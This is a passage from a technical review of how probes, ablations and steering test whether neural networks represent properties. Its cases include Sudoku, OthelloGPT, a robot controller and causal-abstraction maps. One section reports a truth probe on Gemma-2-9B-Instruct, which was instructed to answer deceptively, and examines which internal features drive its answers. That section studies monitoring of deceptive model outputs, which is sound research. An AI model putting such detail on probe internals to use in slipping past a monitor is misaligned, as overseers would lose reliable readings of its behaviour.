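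These heads specialize by type of unit, while the heads in the newer model specialize by region of the grid. The difference probably comes from where the attention starts. In the recurrent network, each of the 81 cells has its own attention pattern, so a single head can make every cell attend to its own row. In the newer model, attention is measured from only the [clues_end] token, where each head has a single pattern and can concentrate on only part of the board.

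Attention maps don't show whether the network needs the information it attends to. Yang and colleagues found some indirect evidence that it does. On harder puzzles, when they added a training penalty that encouraged cells to attend to their 20 peers, the share of boards solved completely rose from 81.9% to 86.3%.

*One Model, Two Roles* tested this more directly by blocking attention in the L updates of its two-role network. The table gives the results on 1,000 test puzzles.

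| Change to attention in L updates | Puzzles solved | Cells correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.2% | 83.6% |
| Each cell's 20 peers blocked | 0.0% | 53.7% |
| Only the 20 peers allowed | 12.8% | 64.2% |
| Only 20 random other cells allowed | 0.0% | 51.1% |

The network clearly needs access to the peers. The comparison with random cells is less certain, because results varied widely between the five trained copies and the difference in cell accuracy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The experiment also treats all 20 peers as one group, so it can't separate the roles of rows, columns and boxes.

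### Othello neurons that detect lines of discs

Othello's rules also act on groups of tiles, the lines of discs that make a move legal. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues counted 1,036 such lines on the board, with 15 to 18 for each possible move. They then looked for neurons that are active when at least one of a set of lines makes a particular move legal.

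They found 610 neurons that did this with an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, counting from 0, such neurons covered 75.2% of the lines. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and allowing more than one move per neuron raised coverage to 90.6%. The Othello network therefore also uses two levels of description. Probes find the state of each tile, and later neurons detect the lines to which the rule applies. The contrast with Sudoku is therefore less sharp than comparing probes alone would suggest.

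Lin and colleagues read their results as evidence that the network is a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent local rules of thumb instead of one compact algorithm. One rule helps the network work out disc colours. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 already holds one of the current player's own discs, and later layers have to correct it. Lin and colleagues describe their report as interim and don't rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm.

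One reader raised a good objection in a comment on the post. A short program for finding legal moves would loop over the board and make a long series of local checks. If a network made those checks in parallel, they would look like unrelated rules, even though a short description could generate them all. The Sudoku neurons are an example, since the 81 cells have separate detectors for a single rule. The same could be true of the Othello neurons that detect lines. The A4 rule is better evidence for rules of thumb because it is only approximately correct.

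Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activation. The questions could cover the state of each tile, the latest move and which discs had just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. This method depends on fitted models and chosen labels, much as a probe does, so the ablations are important.

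For each of the 60 playable tiles, Singh and colleagues chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find neurons for one line and set those neurons' activations to zero. They then compared boards where only that line made the move legal with boards where only the other line did. The table leaves out the 12 playable tiles nearest the centre, where the ablations worked less well.

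| Effect on the legal move | Line whose neurons were removed | Other line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average drop in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the intended line. That holds for the largest falls in probability, but the average logit drop is only 2.7 times as large, or 2.2 times with all 60 tiles included. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. They take this as a sign that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves, which their trees miss.

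## When a readable property counts as represented

Whether the network in the Sudoku study represents rows, columns and boxes depends partly on what "represents" means. It could mean only that a probe can read them. A stricter definition would also require evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, or that wrong readings explain the network's mistakes. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow use probes to locate information and a patch to test whether the model uses it, so their claim draws on both definitions.

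### Information as a finding in itself

On the most permissive view, a probe measures how much information the activations contain about a property, which is worth knowing whether or not the network uses that information. Pimentel and colleagues took this view when they argued for using the most accurate probe available. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and several co-authors moved towards a compromise, searching for probes that are both accurate and simple. A complex probe may learn the task itself, which is why earlier researchers such as Alain and Bengio preferred simple ones. But a probe that isn't trained for accuracy can't show whether the property is there. Reporting only accuracy or only simplicity makes the result easy to game, so it is better to report the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

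Unit presence does as well as possible by this standard because one of the simplest kinds of probe reads it perfectly. For cell digits, the study reports accuracy only for simple probes, at about 80%, and nobody has measured it for more complex ones.

On this view, a modest version of the Sudoku claim holds. At a single token, the network provides a summary of the board that no input token contains, and a linear probe can extract more about units than about cells from it. This does not show whether the later layers need that summary.

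### Use and the possibility of error

Other researchers reserve the word "represent" for information that the network uses. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding (2023) sets three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding includes the last condition so that representation can explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation can explain why it fails.

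Suppose the Sudoku model places a second 9 in row 3. If a probe applied just before that move detects no 9 in the row, the model's misrepresentation of the row explains the mistake. If the probe correctly detects the first 9, the mistake comes from how the later layers used that information.

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. A correct reading for row 3 explains a legal move only together with an account of how the network gets from the reading to the move. If so, the possibility of error shouldn't be a test for whether something is a representation.

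*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, allows for error at an earlier stage. If a representation only has to carry information, it cannot be wrong. If the information must also be in a usable format, such as one a linear decoder can read, the mistakes of the best possible linear decoder may count as misrepresentations.

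In Sudoku, this would mean that the network misrepresents about a fifth of its clues, because the cell-digit probes get that many wrong, even if no linear decoder could do better. That is odd, because swapping two digits within the same units leaves every candidate unchanged, so confusing the two boards does the network no harm. Harding's condition on use avoids this problem, because a misreading would count as misrepresentation only if the network used the property.

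*Use and usability* also points out that one part of a system can't use information that doesn't reach it. The unit-presence probes are still perfect after layer 8 of the Sudoku model, but this is the last layer, so only the unembedding can use the probed vector, to choose the token after [clues_end]. The perfect score at layer 8 is therefore weaker evidence of a working representation than the same score at layer 4.

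The model's errors would allow a direct test of Harding's third condition. The model failed to solve about 2.5% of the 150,000 test puzzles, or roughly 3,750. A researcher could find the first placement in each failed trace that repeats a digit in a unit, then read the unit-presence probes just before it, with their thresholds refitted for that stage of the puzzle. If wrong readings are much more common there than before legal moves, the errors can be explained in terms of units. The test would exclude some failed traces, because a wrong digit can be legal when the model places it.

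### Properties that a network doesn't need

Much of the case for counting a property as represented only if the network uses it comes from networks that encode properties irrelevant to their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They made versions of the training data that each held one grammatical property constant. In the tense version, the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense in all 69,652 training pairs, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer.

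For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs from the full collection, in which tense does vary. They then trained probes on both sets of networks to predict whether a sentence was in the present or past tense, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was singular or plural. The table gives the probe accuracies, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages its internal states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

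| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across four kinds of network and three properties, holding the property constant lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly in two of the twelve cases.

Some of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the same network's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense, from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number, and from 72.3% to 63.9% for object number. The pretrained vectors therefore accounted for most of the above-chance accuracy for tense, but less than half of it for the other two properties. In artificial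 tasks, networks also encoded properties that varied randomly with respect to the task.

These networks are older and simpler than transformers, and the probes were small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. The Sudoku model also learned its token vectors only from puzzles, so it could not have inherited such properties from pretrained vectors. But a network can evidently encode a property that training does not reward, and a similar experiment would be easy to run on Sudoku. A researcher could train the same architecture on 9 × 9 Latin squares, which have the row and column rules but no boxes, then probe for whether a digit is present in each box. If box presence were as easy to read as in the Sudoku model, the box probes' perfect accuracy would be little evidence that the Sudoku model represents the rules.

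Removal experiments test more directly whether a network uses a property. Tiwari and colleagues credit Elazar and colleagues (2021) with making the distinction between readable and used information explicit through amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has identified and measures how the network's behaviour changes. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the network's performance depended on it.

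The Sudoku study replaces three readings at a time and never removes unit presence entirely. Removing all 243 probe directions could take away as many as 243 of the 576 dimensions, so there would be a serious risk of damaging the model generally. Removing the same number of random dimensions would control for this. If the model still solved puzzles without the unit directions, it would have some other way of respecting the rules.

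### What a truth probe contains

A removal experiment can also show which parts of a probe direction matter. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in the truth-probe experiment mentioned earlier. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

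They split the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is on this input. The list had 16,384 features, most of them inactive at any one time. Since the probe computes w·h, feature i contributes about fᵢ·(w·dᵢ) to its output.

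Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's answer, meaning how much the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" changes when fᵢ changes slightly. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, well above the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features closest to the probe direction were not the ones to which the answer was most sensitive.

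Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. As in the earlier averages, removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped about 1%. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's own output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

The headline figure of 27% is among the more favourable of these results. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were removed, but fell to 10% when all 126 were removed, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and removed them on the other half, 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. That gap is much narrower, although random features still flipped only 1%.

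Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses that direction at least some of the time. Removing only the 16 features most closely aligned with it flipped 6.8%. Alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of w·dᵢ = 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both alignment and activation, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

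It is less clear that the shared features encode truth. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence for "True". A feature that only favours the word "True" would produce a similar pattern, so the result is stronger evidence that the features control the answer than that they encode truth.

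These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, and the 0.98 and the 18.1% have no direct equivalents in Sudoku. The warning about probe weights still applies, because the cosines between candidate probes also compare weight vectors without accounting for how much the activations vary along them. The cosines therefore can't show which parts of those directions the Sudoku model uses.

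### Three grades of evidence in a robot controller

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines three grades of evidence between reading a property and controlling the network with it. The paper studies π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The property is task progress, labelled as the fraction of time remaining in the task.

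A property is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it accurately on new data of the same kind. This allows shortcuts, such as when a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction is trained only on instructions about a red mug and may always output the red mug's height. *Strong decodability* rules this out by requiring the same probe to stay accurate, without retraining, when the inputs on which the property depends change, such as the name of the object.

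*Steerability* requires an edit to the activations. If z is the activation vector, w the probe's weight vector, ζ the current value of the property and ζ′ the desired value, the edited vector is

z̃ = z + ((ζ′ − ζ) / ‖w‖²)·w.

For w = (3, 4), raising the reading by 0.2 means adding (0.024, 0.032), since 3 × 0.024 + 4 × 0.032 = 0.2. The property is steerable if the edited network acts as it would on a real input with the value ζ′, not just if its output changes.

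Task progress was weakly decodable, with an R² of 0.95 at the first layer of the language component. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's output hardly changed. They then trained a new probe at layer 10, adding examples with changed instructions, all labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33. Steering at the first layer had no effect on the progress readings at later layers, and it didn't bring the robot's actions close to those from a later stage of the task.

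Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable. Strong decodability is doubtful by their definition, which requires the probe to generalise without retraining. The new probe passed only after training on changed instructions, so it may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

In an experiment in their appendix, they named a different fruit in ten episodes, and the robot reached for the original one every time. The first probe may therefore have correctly read progress on what the robot was actually doing. The second probe shows that the activations carry information about the changed instruction, but the change seems to have had no effect on which fruit the robot chose. This would be another case of a decodable property that the network doesn't use.

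The failed steering test was also narrow, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge, because they tried only one direction at one layer with one edit size. In the Othello experiments, edits often had to cover several layers to work.

For Sudoku, the closest existing test of strong decodability is applying the [clues_end] probes to later points in the trace. Their ranking still holds there, but their yes-or-no answers become unreliable, so unit presence passes only if the researcher may refit the threshold. A cleaner test would use boards unlike any real puzzle. On a board whose only clue is a 9 in R3C5, the probes should be positive for a 9 in row 3, column 5 and the top middle box, and negative for everything else. The study's patch doesn't establish steerability, because Kniazev and Fijalkow never compare the patched model's output with its output on a board that really has the extra digit.

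### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

If decoding is too weak a test, researchers usually intervene on the network instead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that interventions have the same problem as probes. It criticizes *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by swapping the algorithm's variables between inputs and checking that the network responds as the algorithm would.

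In one of their tasks, a network gets four items and must decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). A natural algorithm makes the two comparisons first and then checks whether their results agree. Suppose the left pair matches on one input and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. On a second input, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy that result into the algorithm's run on the first input, it treats both pairs as not matching, and its answer changes to yes.

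To make the same swap in the network, the researcher needs an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the left comparison. The researcher applies the map to the activations from both inputs, copies those coordinates from one to the other, reverses the map and runs the remaining layers. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

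Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that if alignment maps are unrestricted, one exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that there are at most countably many inputs, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. It also assumes that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

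If every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies both inputs, computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and arranges the coordinates so that the edited activations produce that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. In a small network with random weights, a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on the matching task. In Pythia language models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on a task that involves completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They also fitted the algorithm to two small trained models that can't do this task, though less accurately. The proof doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

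In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't support the intuition with an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they as well as nonlinear maps may learn part of the task.

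Testing a map on new inputs offers some protection against mistaking memorisation for representation. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low, so it had probably memorised the training names. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

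The Sudoku patch gives the researcher much less freedom than these maps, because its directions come from probes trained only to read the board. The objection applies more strongly to the claim that the network works with units *instead of* cells. Two Sudoku algorithms could produce the same moves, one by storing which digits each unit contains and the other by storing the digit in each cell and checking its 20 peers. With flexible enough maps, a researcher could probably fit either algorithm to the same network.

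An exact unit code at [clues_end] would violate the second assumption, because two boards that differ by a swap of digits would have the same activations there. A map that covered the whole layer could still distinguish the boards by using the earlier clue tokens. Comparing the two algorithms would therefore require putting the same limits on both maps and testing them on kinds of boards not used to fit them.

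### The state a network falls back on

Vafa, Chang and colleagues argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that a network's world model shows in how it generalises from a small amount of new data, and they use no internal measurements. Their *inductive bias probe* starts with a proposed state, such as the position on an Othello board. The researcher randomly labels each state 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled inputs, and records its predictions for other inputs. Repeating this with new random labels shows which inputs the network tends to treat alike.

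For a finite set of states, they use two measures:

- R-IB is the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- D-IB is 1 minus the chance that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

A network that gives every input the same answer has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so both measures are needed. Random labels for two different states agree half the time, so a network that learned every label separately would have a D-IB of about 0.5.

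In Othello, different orders of play can lead to the same board, and a network that has learned the board should treat those orders alike. It should also distinguish between different boards that have the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues report that their Othello networks were biased towards the set of legal next moves instead of the board. Another of their networks predicted planetary orbits accurately, but after fine-tuning on a small set of gravitational forces, it predicted forces poorly, and the law that best described its predictions made no physical sense.

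The Othello result is consistent with the earlier probes and edits. A network can compute legal moves from the discs encoded in its middle layers, as the edits suggest, and still rely mostly on the legal moves when it learns something new. Legal moves are close to the output, which may make them easier to use during fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues see two advantages of their test over ordinary probes. When several descriptions of the state are decodable, a probe doesn't show which one the network uses. A probe's result can also depend on how the researcher writes the state, as it did with black and white discs. Their test depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state, so labeling discs "black" or "mine" gives the same result, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label to the other. But the result still depends on the state the researcher proposes, and the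 test can't show where in the network the information is.

On a solvable Sudoku board, candidates and unit presence determine each other, so two such boards have the same legal moves exactly when they have the same unit presence and the same filled cells. A bias towards legal moves is evidence against a world model in Othello, but in Sudoku it would be the same thing as a bias towards the constraint-unit description.

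The test could still compare that description with two alternatives. Boards that differ only by a swap of digits within the same units would show whether the network relies on individual cells. The solver always enters naked singles first, so boards with the same naked singles but different candidates elsewhere would show whether the network relies only on its next move.

### Applying the standards to constraint units

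The table applies these standards to the published Sudoku results.

| Standard | Unit presence | Cell digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearly decodable information | Yes, perfectly in the middle layers | Partly, with about 80% accuracy |
| Use | Some evidence from the patch, without control directions | No test |
| Errors that explain the network's mistakes | No test | No test |
| Strong decodability | Partly, if the threshold may change along the trace | No test |
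| Steerability | No comparison with a real altered board | No test |
| Fit to an algorithm under a limited map | One linear edit, no rival algorithm | No test |
| State on which the network falls back | No test | No test |

Kniazev and Fijalkow patched only the unit directions, so units and cells can be compared only by the first standard. Anyone who requires that the network use a property has some evidence for unit presence, but none yet that the network uses cell digits less. Patching the cell-digit probe directions in the same way would begin to test this.

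Harding's condition on misrepresentation has slightly more support than the table shows. The patch makes the activations indicate a digit that isn't on the board, and the model then avoids a correct placement. If the patch works as intended, it creates an artificial misrepresentation that leads to the kind of error the condition requires. It doesn't show that misrepresentations cause the mistakes the model makes without the patch.

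### Where the positions differ

Much of the disagreement is about what "represented" means. No one here denies that the Sudoku probes found something, or claims that perfect accuracy proves the model uses it. Still, some possible results would support one position over another.

If the model solved puzzles just as well with every unit direction removed, researchers who treat the presence of information as a finding in itself could keep their claim. Those who require the model to use that information would have to give up their claim or argue that the removal had missed a second copy. The choice between these views depends on what the claim is for. Monitoring a network requires only a reliable reading, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe was useful for detecting when the robot had stalled even though it failed as a way to steer. To explain how the network chooses its moves, researchers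 need to know what information the later layers use.

Researchers who agree that use matters still disagree about what effect an edit must have to show it. Kniazev and Fijalkow count a large fall in one logit as evidence of use. Bhardwaj and colleagues would require the edited network to behave as it does on a real input that has the new value. This test is much harder to pass and would rule out many edits that only disrupt the network.

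The restriction to linear maps is a harder problem. As with probes, the architecture gives a good reason to take a successful linear reading of units seriously. It gives a weaker reason to dismiss cells when a linear reading of them fails, because later layers can also use information that no linear probe can read. Sutter and colleagues leave the choice of maps to each case, so anyone who claims that the network uses units instead of cells needs to state which maps they allow.

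Finally, Harding ties representation to the task the system performs, while Vafa and colleagues look at what the network does with a new one. The Sudoku model could meet Harding's standard and fail Vafa and colleagues' if it used unit presence to choose moves but relied on something else after fine-tuning. *Representation in large language models* favors a general account that doesn't depend on the task. Harding's standard seems more relevant to a network trained only to solve Sudoku, because Kniazev and Fijalkow's claim is about how the model solves puzzles. A claim that the model had learned the rules in a form it could apply elsewhere would have to meet Vafa and colleagues' standard.
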